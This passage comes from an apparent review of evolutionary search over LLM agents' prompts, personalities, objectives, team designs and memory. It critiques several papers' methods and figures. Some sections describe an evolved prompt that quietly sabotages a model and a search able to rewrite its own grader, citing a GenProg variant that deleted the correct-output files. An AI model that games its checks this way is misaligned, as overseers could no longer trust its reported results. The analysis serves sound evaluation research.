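Newer systems have superseded both of these, and they give the model much more information about what went wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single agent that may contain several prompts. In each round, GEPA runs a chosen variant on a few tasks and gives a language model the full record, including the reasoning, the tool outputs and messages such as compiler errors. The model works out which instruction caused the failures and rewrites it. If the new variant does better on those few tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds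 it to the pool.

GEPA treats each validation question as a separate objective, so a variant can stay on the Pareto front because it alone solves one question, even if its average score is poor. The more questions a variant leads on, the more likely it is to become a parent. On four tasks, choosing parents this way raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always mutated the current best variant.

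Across six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, using about 3,900 test runs per task. Reinforcement learning on the model's weights reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs, though it scored higher than GEPA on competition mathematics, 38 to 32. The prompts transferred fairly well to another model. Prompts evolved on Qwen raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This somewhat eases the worry that a configuration fitted to one model will be wrong for the next.

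GEPA's optional crossover combines two lineages by taking the prompt for each part of the agent whole from one or the other. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen's from 54.9 to 52.4. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing, saying crossover should help only once the lineages have learned different things. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), a study of how to optimise the text in a model's context, cites both Promptbreeder and GEPA.

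One of GEPA's experiments suggests that people who check evolved prompts by reading them can miss serious problems. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, so that the search favored prompts that made a model fail while still stating the task correctly. The resulting prompt mixed the normal instructions with odd but seemingly harmless trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's success rate on competition mathematics fell from 76 to 10 percent, and most of its answers ended with the placeholder text from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

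### A personality as a gene

Suzuki and Arita applied the same kind of rewriting to agents' personalities. Each of their 30 agents had one gene, a description of its personality about ten words long. To turn the description into behaviour, they asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a person with that personality. They asked separately about each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds and stored the answers as a fixed strategy. If the model gave no clear answer after ten further attempts, the program chose a move at random.

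Every agent then played every other for 20 rounds, with a 5 percent chance that any move was flipped. Mutual cooperation earned 4 points instead of the usual 3. Agents reproduced in proportion to their average score, without crossover, and each child had a 5 percent chance of mutation. To mutate a gene, the program randomly chose a cooperative or selfish tone and prompted the model to rephrase part of the description in that tone. Suzuki and Arita ran 15 trials of 1,000 generations.

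In one trial, cooperation soon fell to about 5 percent of moves and stayed there until around generation 300. The dominant gene was "Pursues personal gain consistently, neglecting mutual or group benefits entirely", which led the model to cooperate after only one of the 16 histories. Cooperation then rose to about 55 percent within 50 generations, slipped to 40, and climbed to about 75 percent by generation 850 under a gene that began "Thrives in teamwork". By generation 900 it had fallen to 15 percent, after the gene "Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs" spread through the population.

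The paper describes that last strategy as almost all defections, but six of the moves it lists are cooperative. It lists the same moves for an earlier gene about valuing collaboration, so one of the two entries may be a mistake.

Across all trials, agents cooperated in 31 percent of moves. Populations defected most of the time, with occasional bursts of cooperation. Cooperative populations ended up with similar wording in different trials, while the wording in selfish ones varied more.

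A readable gene can still mislead people about how an agent will behave. The words in these descriptions usually matched behaviour, and agents whose genes contained "trampling" or "disregard" mostly ended up in mutual defection. But "caring" and "genuinely" were among the five words most associated with successfully exploiting a cooperative opponent, which agents with "caring" in their gene did in about 25 percent of rounds. One such gene was "Prioritizes personal growth and recognition, genuinely caring for others' feelings", which someone skimming a list of personalities could easily mistake for a cooperative one.

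### Which way the mutations lean

Suzuki and Arita steered every mutation towards cooperation or selfishness, so it's no surprise that their populations moved back and forth between cooperative and selfish personalities. Patience or a willingness to forgive could appear only as a side effect of the rewording. This choice explains why the populations moved along that line, but the swings themselves required selection, since a coin flip for each mutation wouldn't take a whole population from 75 to 15 percent in 50 generations.

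A fair coin doesn't guarantee balanced mutation either. Suppose there are only two kinds of gene, and survival is random. If a mutation turns a selfish gene cooperative with probability $a$, and a cooperative gene selfish with probability $b$, the cooperative share settles at

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If the model succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts to make an agent more cooperative but only 40 percent of its attempts to make one more selfish, the share of cooperative agents settles at two thirds, even without selection for cooperation. Selection can overcome this bias, but the bias will have most influence on genes that hardly affect the score, and those may include genes that matter for safety.

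Running the search with survivors chosen at random would measure this bias by showing where the genes drift without selection. Suzuki and Arita don't report such a run, but they do report a control in which the gene is the list of 16 moves itself and a mutation flips one or two of them. Cooperation averaged 50 percent in the control, compared with 31 percent with personalities. But bit flips are biased too, since without selection they produce strategies that cooperate after half of all histories. The control also removes the language model from both the mutation and the step from gene to behaviour, so it doesn't show which of them lowered cooperation.

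The step from gene to behaviour is a plausible cause. When Suzuki and Arita tested their seven starting personalities, the most selfish cooperated after about 10 percent of game histories and the most cooperative after only about 70 percent. In the 2023 version of the study, the prompt also told every agent, whatever its personality, to maximize its own money regardless of what the other player got. Evolution could not remove this instruction, which conflicted with the cooperative genes.

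Other models may lean the opposite way. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports experiments that set each of five standard personality traits to extremes in several models. Agreeableness had the strongest effect on cooperation in every model, but no setting made a model clearly exploitative. The paper suggests safety training may be the reason. If that's right, a search using such a model might find no ruthless agents because the model won't act ruthlessly, even where ruthlessness would be an advantage. Repeating the search with a less restrained model could give a very different result.

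In one of Promptbreeder's operators, the model received a list of existing prompts and generated another. When the list ran from worst to best, the model tended to produce a prompt very similar to the last entry. Fernando and colleagues got more variety by falsely telling the model that the list ran from best to worst.

Yildirim avoided these problems by keeping the language model out of the evolution. His 18-gene strategies changed only through coin-flip crossover and a 2 percent chance of flipping each gene. A population of 50 strategies evolved for 100 generations, playing matches of 150 rounds, and the best 10 percent passed unchanged into the next generation. In the stressful environment, agents had separate 5 percent chances of making the wrong move, losing their memory of the game, and seeing the opponent's move in advance. All payoffs halved in 2 percent of rounds, and the reward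 for exploiting a cooperator doubled in 10 percent.

Cooperation stayed near 50 percent in the calm environment. Under stress it fell for about 35 generations, partly recovered until about generation 70, and fell again. Yildirim attributes the decline to sustained stress. But all five disturbances ran together, so the decline could equally come from one of them, the doubled reward for exploitation, which gives agents a direct incentive to defect.

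The language model, which only described the winners, named one champion "The Paranoid Pacifist", although 14 of that champion's 18 genes code for defection. Keeping the model out of mutation removes one source of bias, but using it to explain the results can introduce another.

### Norms and written constitutions

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, adapted another of Axelrod's models, in which agents can cheat and punish cheaters. Seven GPT-4 agents take a test worth about 50 points. An agent can cheat for 30 extra points, but everyone finds out. The agents then discuss the results, and any speaker can give up 20 points to take 90 from someone else. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if an agent expects fewer than one punishment for every three times it cheats.

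The genes are two numbers in the agent's prompt that rate its boldness and vengefulness from 1 to 7. Before evolving anything, Horiguchi and colleagues compared groups with high and low values. Groups high on both punished most, but behaviour varied widely between repeats. In some rounds everyone punished everyone, while in others mutual threat prevented conflict. When an honest agent punished a cheat, another cheat sometimes retaliated to defend the first.

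Where nearly everyone cheated, agents punished those who had tried to enforce the rule, on the grounds that they were disturbing the order. The paper presents this as the emergence of a metanorm, but it is closer to the reverse of what Axelrod meant by the term, which was punishing people who fail to punish cheats. The agents arrived through discussion at a norm that protects cheating.

In the evolutionary run, the two highest scorers left two copies each, the middle three left one, and the lowest two left none. One agent then received a random new value for boldness or vengefulness. There was no crossover, and the mutation did not use a language model. Over 40 rounds of selection, the initially scattered population converged, and its average boldness and vengefulness moved around intermediate values. Horiguchi and colleagues conclude that agents do best with a balance of the two. But random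 numbers from 1 to 7 average 4 anyway, and with only seven agents, the descendants of a few can take over by luck, so the run is weak evidence that moderation is beneficial.

Selecting agents by rank can also favour harming others, even where the payoffs seem to discourage it. Punishing earns an agent no points, but its target loses 70 more points than it does, so punishing can move the agent ahead of a rival.

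Horiguchi and colleagues also replaced the numbers with free-text personalities that a model rephrased. The rate of cheating stayed high in one of five trials, while cheats quickly disappeared in two. The researchers think the outcome depended on which personalities happened to be in the first pool. If so, a developer who ran such a search only once could get an honest group or a dishonest one from the same rules.

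In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved a constitution, a list of rules in order of priority, shared by a group of six agents. The agents form two teams on a 6 × 6 grid, one collecting wood for a shelter and the other collecting stone and gems for a market. They can also send messages, steal and attack. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so at most two remain after 40 turns.

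The score for a constitution is

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C),$$

where $P$ is the share of the projects completed, $V$ the share of agents still alive, and $C$ the amount of conflict. Because the Overseer always removes four of the six, $V$ can't exceed a third and the maximum score is 0.6. Any group that avoids killing its own members gets the same 0.1 for survival, so among peaceful groups the score measures only productivity.

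Three populations of up to ten constitutions evolved side by side for 30 rounds. A language model mutated the constitutions by rewriting one parent at a time, without crossover, and every five rounds the best ones moved to a neighbouring population. The researchers tested each constitution twice during the search and later compared the winner with others over ten runs each.

| Constitution | Score | Projects completed | Social actions |
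|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules. The top rule requires agents to immediately deposit anything they carry that their team needs, and another lets them broadcast only about rich finds. Under the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules, agents spent most of their turns announcing their plans. Kumar and colleagues argue that specific rules make agents predictable to one another, so they have less need to talk. A simpler explanation is that agents in this game have little useful information to share.

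The mutation prompt suggested what kind of rules to try, although according to the paper the search had no explicit guidance towards cooperation. The prompt gave the conflict rate and included questions about whether the rules were specific enough, whether they were in the best order of priority, and whether agents were wasting turns. The winning constitution has specific rules in a strict order, and its agents waste few turns. The search started from the sabotage constitution, and the model removed the conflict in its first round of rewriting, when selection had barely begun. Selection did identify which rules worked.

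The comparison with Claude, Anthropic's model, is also less fair than it looks. The paper says Claude knew the objective, but the prompt it reproduces never mentions the score and says the game has no explicit winner. The prompt also says agents can carry one item at a time, while the paper describes their capacity as unlimited.

A more basic problem is that the stated rules can't produce 91 percent completion. The two projects need 300 units in total, and an agent gathers one unit per turn. With 240 turns between them, the six agents could gather at most 240 units, even if the Overseer removed nobody and no one spent a turn moving or depositing. Either the description of the game or the productivity measure must be wrong. The ranking of the constitutions may still be right, but the size of the advantage is hard to trust until someone reruns the code.

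### Objectives written by a language model

Jaderberg and colleagues evolved 13 reward weights for their capture-the-flag agents, keeping the weights of agents that won. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, let a language model write the entire reward function and gave the search no outside goal.

Each member of a Habitats population is a pair. One half is a short Python program that assigns a reward to every step an agent takes. The other is a policy, a controller trained from scratch by reinforcement learning to earn that reward. Only the reward program evolves. The system then scores every policy under every reward. If $F[i,j]$ is the score of policy $i$ under reward $j$, pair $i$ survives only if

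$$F[i,i] = \max_k F[k,i] \quad \text{and} \quad F[i,i] > F[\text{random},i].$$

The policy must be the best in the population at its own objective and better than random behaviour. An objective dies out if it is too hard to learn or if another policy already satisfies it better. The rule does not require the objective to be useful or safe.

Two separately prompted language models produce the next generation. The Planner receives the table of scores along with measures of quality and diversity. It sets the number of children, selects up to three parents for each, and writes a short directive. The Mutator turns the directive into code. Using two or three parents can work as crossover. With no parents, the model writes a new objective.

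Bolouri and colleagues tested the system on a card table with no rules and on three simulated bodies (a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah"), with three runs of each. Card objectives began with putting cards in ascending order and later combined equal spacing with prime numbers and divisibility. Some cheetahs crawled or jumped on the spot, and one learned a smooth backward gallop after the Planner asked for a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop". The idea for the gallop therefore came from the language model, and selection confirmed that the body could learn it.

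In one card run, a policy trained to solve arithmetic patterns did better on several other objectives than the policies trained for them. Those policies died out, and the population shrank to a narrow range of behaviour. The Planner then proposed new kinds of objective, and variety returned.

The final populations averaged 0.38 on a measure of how differently policies score across the population's rewards, compared with 0.22 without the Planner. But the Planner receives this measure and is instructed to make more radical changes when diversity is low, so a high value is partly a result of the system aiming for it. A separate test is more convincing. The researchers fixed ten card tasks before evolution began and trained a controller to choose among 15 of the evolved policies. After 10,000 practice games, it won 62 percent of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 games.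 With policies evolved without the Planner, the figure was 53 percent. That gap is only suggestive, because each method had three runs, and the comparison with training from scratch leaves out the computation used to evolve the policies.

The choice of language model mattered more than the Planner's presence did in that test. On the card table, final diversity was 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, 62 percent higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110 percent higher than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With all three models, policies scored nearly perfectly on how well they learned their own objectives. So the goals that a search like this considers depend heavily on which model proposes them, and the difference may not show up in competence scores.

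Bolouri and colleagues warn that outside controlled simulations, automatic generation of objectives could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in evaluation or reduce human oversight. They kept their own experiments in sandboxed simulations and saved the code and records of what ran. For real-world use, they ask for sandboxing, restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to halt the system and return to an earlier version. They also note that rewards with different code can lead to the same behaviour. A person approving a reward program would therefore need to watch what the trained policy does as well as read the code.

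## 2024 to 2026: searching over whole agent designs

From 2024, researchers extended the search from prompts to the rest of an agent's design, including which models and tools it uses and how several agents divide up a task. The genes became more varied, and testing became slower because a variant might need to work for hours before it could be scored.

### From prompts to programs

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, treated the whole agent as a computer program. In their method, ADAS, a language model reads an archive of earlier agent programs, writes a new one and tests it. The new program joins the archive, and the cycle repeats. The model can borrow from any archived program, so there is no separate crossover step.

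The archive starts with standard designs written by people. One takes a majority vote among five answers, another criticises and revises its own answer, and another has three agents debate. *GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on six sets of reasoning and programming problems, starting from the same designs. The best handwritten agent averaged 55.6 percent, and the programs ADAS found averaged 67.1 percent.

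Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from ADAS in *EvoMAS*. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, ADAS scored lower than a plain single agent with two of the three models they tried (22.7 percent against 33.2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example). Both groups were comparing ADAS with their own methods, so neither result is neutral.

A program can express almost any agent design, but one coding error can stop it from running. Programs are also harder to restrict than numerical settings, which a person can limit to a range. A search that writes code can bypass a limit unless something outside the program enforces it.

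*EvoAgent* (2024) searches a smaller space. It starts from one agent and uses mutation and crossover to make others with different roles, skills and prompts, then combines their answers by a fixed rule. As Hu and colleagues point out, it doesn't search over the agents' models, their tools or who communicates with whom. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further by having agents modify their own code, and AgentBreeder does so by scoring safety as well as performance.

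### A definition of a configuration

Brookes and colleagues give a formal definition of what their ARTEMIS platform can change. A configuration is

$$C = (P, T, M, \Theta).$$

$P$ is the set of prompts. $T$ is the text about tools that the model reads, such as descriptions, usage instructions and error messages. $M$ says which model does which job, including any rules for sending a request to one model rather than another. $\Theta$ contains the numerical settings, such as temperature, thresholds and time limits. The search looks for

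$$C^* = \arg\max_C f(A; C, B),$$

where $A$ is the agent, $B$ is a benchmark, and $f$ is the fitness of the agent when it runs the benchmark with configuration $C$. One of their agents has 12 prompts and more than 20 parameters. Twenty parameters with ten possible values each would already give $10^{20}$ configurations, before any change to the prompts.

Under this definition, $T$ contains descriptions of tools but not the tools themselves, so a search could make an agent use a dangerous tool more often but couldn't give it a new one. In practice the boundary is less clear, because ARTEMIS finds its genes by scanning the agent's code for parts it could improve. Someone would have to check the resulting list to know what the search can change.

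Memory has no symbol of its own, so its rules would have to be part of the prompts and numerical settings. *AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an agent as a workflow plus separate components for memory, tool use and planning. The memory component has its own prompt, temperature and storage system, and the search can replace the whole component at once.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones

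An ARTEMIS user uploads an agent's code, supplies a benchmark and describes the goal in ordinary language. Language models then mutate and cross versions of each component. ARTEMIS first screens the new versions with tests that take little compute, such as a score from another language model or an automatic check of the code, and runs only the promising ones on the benchmark.

After the genetic algorithm has evolved the components, a second stage uses Bayesian optimisation to choose a combination of the evolved versions. Five versions of each of 12 prompts would give $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, combinations. The paper doesn't report using this second stage in any of its four experiments, so they don't show whether tuning components together works better than tuning them one at a time.

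Quick tests save a lot of time, but they also partly determine which variants are selected. For an agent that speeds up Python code, the full benchmark takes 20 to 30 hours. The search finished three generations in 9 hours, so it can't have run the full benchmark on even one variant and must have chosen the winner using something quicker.

Other researchers train a model to do the filtering. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on examples of agents and their scores to predict how well new designs would do. Its predictions ranked designs well, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but they tested it on only about 22 agents, a tenth of the 220 examples they collected.

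A filter like this may wrongly reject a design that looks unlike anything in its training data. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PokeGym*, allow for this in a system that evolves agents for a three-dimensional Pokémon game. Their predictor scores each new configuration several times with random parts of its network switched off. The system then plays the game with the configuration that has the highest value of

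$$U = \mu + \lambda\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is how much the predictions disagree, and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement counts. An unfamiliar design can therefore get a real test even if its predicted score is mediocre.

### Four agents and uneven evidence

Most of the ARTEMIS paper's authors work for TurinTech AI, which develops the platform. They plan to release the code of the four agents but not the full platform, so outsiders will be able to test the evolved agents but not repeat the search.

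| Agent's task | Measure | Before | After | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Problems passing every test | 66.0% | 75.0% | 0.10 |
| Speeding up Python code | Performance score | 0.891 | 0.981 | < 0.05 in the text, < 0.005 in a table |
| Difficult mathematics | Average tokens used | 12,033 | 7,329 | < 0.000001 |
| Difficult mathematics | Correct answers | 82% | 78% | 0.277 in the text, 0.478 in a table |
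| Primary-school mathematics | Correct answers | 59% | 81% | < 0.001 |

The paper's headline figures are hard to compare because some are relative gains and others are in percentage points. The contest agent's "13.6%" improvement is relative, a gain of 9 points from a base of 66, while the "22%" for primary-school mathematics is a gain of 22 points.

For the contest agent, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 59.4 to 72.6 percent before the prompt search and 68.9 to 81.1 percent after it. A separate search that changed the agent's problem-solving strategy reached 72.2 percent. The paper gives a p-value of 0.10 for both results, which is odd because the gains differ in size. If the runs were independent, the intervals would imply p-values of about 0.05 for the prompt search and 0.18 for the strategy search. The new prompts probably helped, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

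The results of the agent that speeds up code varied widely between projects. Its score rose from 36.1 to 43.3 percent on one Python library and fell by 0.1 points on another. Brookes and colleagues warn that the improvements may be specific to the benchmark.

The primary-school mathematics agent provides the best evidence of improvement. It runs on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which often got stuck in loops or made arithmetic mistakes. The search ran for two generations with a population of three and selected the winner using 50 problems, on which accuracy rose by 26 points. On a larger set of 300 problems, averaged over three runs, the gain was 22 points. The paper doesn't say whether the 300 included the original 50, but if they did, the gain on the other 250 would still be about 21 points.

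The winning prompt tells the model to break the problem into small steps, write out every calculation and check each one, which is sensible but fairly ordinary advice. A search this small gives selection few candidates to choose from, so the improvement probably came more from a language model rewriting a poor prompt than from evolution. Asking a model for six rewrites and keeping the best would have been a useful comparison.

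### What a cost score teaches an agent to skip

The token-saving agent, which gave up on the most expensive problems, shows how a score for cost can change what an agent attempts. Suppose fitness is the number of problems solved minus a price $\lambda$ for each token. If a problem would take $c$ tokens and the agent has probability $p$ of solving it, attempting it adds

$$p - \lambda c$$

to the expected score, while giving up at no cost adds zero. Selection therefore favours agents that give up whenever $p < \lambda c$. If solving one problem is worth 100,000 tokens, an agent should skip a problem that would take 60,000 tokens and that it has an even chance of solving, because 0.5 − 0.6 is negative.

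The agent is working correctly by this measure, but its user may disagree, because people often want help most with the hardest problems. The same pressure would act against any expensive step that rarely changes the score, such as a second check before deleting a file.

In ARTEMIS, a user can ask for high accuracy at reasonable cost, and a language model interprets that goal when judging the results. Nobody has to choose $\lambda$, so the trade-off between correct answers and tokens may never be stated as a number that someone could question.

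The median cost per problem fell by 36.2 percent, so the savings came from ordinary problems as well as from giving up. The evolved prompt calls for the final answer with as little working as possible. The paper reports a 36.9 percent reduction in average tokens, though the counts in its table give 39.1 percent.

The search could also rewrite the grader. The configuration files hold prompts for both the agent that solves the problems and a second agent that marks the answers right or wrong, and ARTEMIS changed both agents' instructions. The grader's new instructions look harmless, and measured accuracy fell slightly, so there is no sign that the grader became more lenient. But a search that can edit its grader could raise its score without solving anything, as one GenProg variant did by deleting the files that held the correct outputs. The before-and-after comparison would be more reliable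 if the same grader had marked both sets of answers.

Hu and colleagues do write down the price of computation. They score a configuration $C$ on task $q$ by

$$R(q, C) = \text{Metrics}(q, C) - \beta \cdot \text{Cost}(C),$$

where the first term is a quality score from 0 to 100 and the cost is the number of tokens plus 1,000 for every second of running time. On a set of 460 reasoning questions, raising $\beta$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ reduced average token use from 952,000 to 709,000 and accuracy from 49.1 to 45.4 percent. Lowering $\beta$ further made little difference. Publishing results for several values of $\beta$ lets a user see the trade-off before choosing one.

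### Evolving teams of agents

EvoMAS, the system that Hu and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services, evolves teams of agents. A configuration is

$$C = (G, \{A_i\}, V_{\text{in}}, V_{\text{out}}), \qquad A_i = (b_i, p_i, \Gamma_i).$$

$G$ records which agents pass their work to which others. Each agent $A_i$ has a model $b_i$, a prompt $p_i$ and a set of tools $\Gamma_i$. The last two terms of $C$ specify which agents receive the task and which give the answer. Here the tools are genes, so the search can give an agent a new tool or take one away.

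The search runs again for every task. A language model, the meta-model, picks a few configurations from a pool, adapts them to the task and runs them. At first the pool contains human designs, such as a vote among six agents or a debate. The search then takes a few more steps, usually three, and makes one new variant at each step:

- With probability 0.8, it mutates the best variant so far. The meta-model reads the record of that variant's run, looks for the main cause of failure, and changes one type of gene (prompts, models, tools or lines of communication). It may make that type of change in several agents at once.
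- With probability 0.2, it crosses the two best variants. The child inherits all its lines of communication from one parent. For each position in the team, the meta-model then takes the agent from either parent or combines the two.

Like McAndrews's crossover, this keeps related genes together.

A language model judges each variant's work, because the search has no access to the correct answers. The search uses the best variant to complete the task and adds it to the pool. The meta-model also writes a short summary of which changes helped, and later searches can consult it.

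On the hard reasoning tasks, EvoMAS scored 58.7 percent when it could mix three models, 10.5 points higher than EvoAgent's best result of 48.2 percent. EvoAgent got that result using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and EvoMAS scored 44.5 percent when its agents were limited to the same model. With Qwen3-235B, however, EvoMAS led by 52.8 to 43.5. Much of the 10.5-point lead may therefore come from being able to choose among models.

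The results on software bugs are stronger. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, EvoMAS fixed 42.7 percent of 500 real bugs, compared with 33.6 percent for a single agent. It used about 29 million tokens and nearly 11 hours per bug, while the single agent used 2.3 million tokens and half an hour. Running the single agent ten times and having a language model choose the best attempt took 40 million tokens and still fixed only 37.8 percent. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the paper reports 79.1 percent for EvoMAS, but an appendix gives 72.2 percent for what appears to be the same test.

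Much of the benefit seems to come from what EvoMAS keeps between tasks. On the 460 reasoning questions, it scored 40.4 percent when it started afresh each time and 49.1 percent when it kept the growing pool and the summaries. The best design in the original pool scored 42.9 percent without any evolution. The difference between 40.4 and 42.9 could be chance, but these figures are no evidence that a few steps of evolution help much on a single task.

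Hu and colleagues also report that teams typically shrank from 7–19 agents to 3–5. In one run, five of six agents made the same mistake, and the agent collecting their votes recovered the right answer by redoing the calculation. The meta-model responded with a smaller team that had two solvers and a dedicated verifier.

Neither mutation nor crossover should be able to turn a team of 19 agents into a team of 4, because a mutation may not add or remove agents and a crossover must keep one parent's whole communication structure. The team may have shrunk when the meta-model first adapted a design from the pool, or the meta-model may have broken the rules. The ban on adding or removing agents is a sentence in the mutation prompt, and the validation described in the paper catches only malformed files and missing fields. Anyone relying on such a rule for safety would need a program that counts the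 agents before and after each change.

### What crossover adds

Crossover is central to the usual argument for evolving agents, but there is little evidence that it helps. Neither the ARTEMIS paper nor the EvoMAS paper tests a version of its search with crossover removed. An EvoMAS search has three steps with a 0.2 chance of crossover at each, so it has a 51 percent chance ($0.8^3$) of never using crossover. Mutation could therefore account for most of EvoMAS's success.

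Ebrahimi and colleagues rely on crossover much more heavily. Their search keeps five agent programs and makes two children per generation, usually for 15 generations. A language model writes each child after reading two parents' code and scores, and up to three successful and six failed runs from each. The model doesn't see the correct answers. It combines the parents and adds new ideas in the same step, so crossover and mutation always happen together.

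This search averaged 82.0 percent on the six sets of problems, compared with 67.1 for ADAS with the same number of evaluations. The main ablation (a test that removes one part of a system) removed the records of successful and failed runs. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics in several languages fell from 91.6 to 56.7 percent, but on abstract visual puzzles it fell only from 58.0 to 56.7. Both versions used crossover, so the test measures the value of the records.

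Even the large effect is less impressive than it looks, because much of it came from fixing a formatting problem. The handwritten starting agents solved at most 12.5 percent of the grade-school problems, which is implausibly low for a capable 2026 model. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that error messages in the records could reveal that agents were returning answers in the wrong format, and that successful children corrected the format. AFlow, a tree search that doesn't use crossover, scored 92.0 percent on the same problems.

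The version without run records is also comparable with ADAS because both started from the same designs and had the same budget. It scored 56.7 percent on the mathematics problems, compared with 40.6 percent for ADAS, and 56.7 percent on the puzzles, compared with 55.8 percent. These results are mildly encouraging for crossover between selected parents, but the two methods also differ in how they choose which programs to keep and what they show the language model.

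Li and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a crossover ablation for whole agents. One step of their search replaces a component, such as the memory or the planner, with another from a shared pool. Removing this step lowered the success rate on simulated household tasks from 80.6 to 73.9 percent and accuracy on mathematics from 62.8 to 58.8 percent. Removing mutation instead lowered them to 76.1 and 56.2 percent. Reusing good components therefore seems about as valuable as inventing new ones. But the replacement comes from a pool that includes human designs, not from a second parent, so the result supports reuse more than crossover.

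Some searches recombine designs without pairing parents. *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) merges the workflows of a whole population into one graph, in which each link is a step that some agent took. A new agent is a path through the graph. The search favours links used by successful agents, but also gives extra weight to links that few agents have tried. One child can therefore combine steps from many agents, which makes its lineage harder to trace than that of a child with two parents.

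*LEMCA* (2026), which designs control systems rather than language-model agents, compares a genetic algorithm with simpler ways of using the same language model. Repeatedly improving the best design, or continuing one long conversation, tended to get stuck early, while the genetic algorithm kept finding better designs. But the simpler methods lacked both a population and crossover, so keeping several different designs might be enough to explain the advantage, even without crossover.

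Agrawal and colleagues' comparison is still the cleanest test of crossover. For agents with several prompts, adding crossover helped one model slightly and hurt another. Crossover improved results in Axelrod's 1987 runs, but his mutations were random. A language model can read a record of failures and propose a useful change without a second parent, so crossover may have less to add.

A researcher could easily test this in EvoMAS by repeating the search with crossover and with the crossover probability set to zero, keeping the number of evaluations the same. When Hu and colleagues ran EvoMAS on the 460 reasoning questions in 11 different orders, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If repeated searches vary by about that much, 11 runs of each version should be enough to detect a difference of 1.5 points.

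## 2025 to 2026: searching over how agents remember

EvoMAS gained more from what it kept between tasks than from evolving a new team for each one. From late 2025, several groups began searching over how agents remember. In Lindgren's model, only the length of a strategy's memory could evolve. A language-model agent's memory has many more parts, including rules for what to write down, how to look it up and how to present it to the model.

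### From a conversation to an answer

Suppose a user tells an office assistant that her meeting with a supplier has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. The assistant stores this as either the full conversation or a short note that a language model writes. Later it may consolidate its notes, for example by merging two that record the same change. It may also forget some, by deleting them or ranking them lower. When the user asks when she is seeing the supplier, the assistant retrieves the few items that seem most relevant. It then composes them into text, perhaps sorting them by date or working out which day "next Thursday" was, and the model uses this text to answer.

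A mistake at an early stage limits every later stage. If the agent writes down only that the supplier meeting has moved, no retrieval setting can recover the new day.

### EvolveMem's settings

*EVOLVEMEM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on retrieval and answering. In the EvolveMem system, a language model turns conversations into notes, each with an importance score and a list of the people and places it mentions. If two notes share at least 80 percent of their words, the system keeps only the more important one. A note's importance falls by 0.05 a day to a minimum of 0.15, so a note that starts at 0.90 reaches the minimum after 15 days. The note stays in the store after that, so forgetting mostly means that it ranks lower.

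EvolveMem looks for notes in three ways: by keyword, by similarity of meaning, and by the people and places in the question. For each question, it ranks the notes by

$$\text{score} = \text{match} + a \cdot \text{importance} + b \cdot \text{recency} + \text{mentions}.$$

The match term combines the results of the three searches, recency is higher for newer notes, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The mentions term rises by 0.05 each time a new question mentions someone or something in the note, up to 0.30.

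The mentions term could affect the ranking more than it should. Reciprocal rank fusion, one way to combine the searches, adds $1/(k + \text{rank})$ for each search. With the common choice of $k = 60$, a note that comes first in all three searches gets 3/61, or about 0.049. A single increase in the mentions term adds slightly more than that. Unless the code rescales these terms, a note about someone the user often mentions could outrank the note that best answers the question.

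The search can change these settings:

| Setting | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Notes retrieved by each of the three searches | 3–30 |
| Notes passed to the model (the context budget) | 6–30 |
| Fusion mode | Sum, weighted sum or reciprocal rank |
| Weight of each search | 0.1–2.5 |
| Answer style | Six options, such as concise or explanatory |
| Half-life for recency | A number of days, or off |
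| Extra steps | Search again without people's names, split the question, reflect, check the answer |
| Overrides | Separate values for each category of question |

### Revert, explore or apply

The search starts with keyword search alone, retrieving five notes. In each round, EvolveMem answers a set of questions and logs every answer beside the correct one, with the notes it retrieved. A language model reads the log, diagnoses the failures and proposes a change $\Delta\theta_r$. If $\theta_r$ is the configuration in round $r$ and $f_r$ is its score, the next configuration is

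$$\theta_{r+1} = \begin{cases} \theta^* & \text{if } f_{r-1} - f_r > \tau \\ \theta_r \oplus \eta & \text{if } |f_r - f_{r-1}| < \epsilon \text{ for two rounds} \\ \text{clamp}(\theta_r \oplus \Delta\theta_r) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

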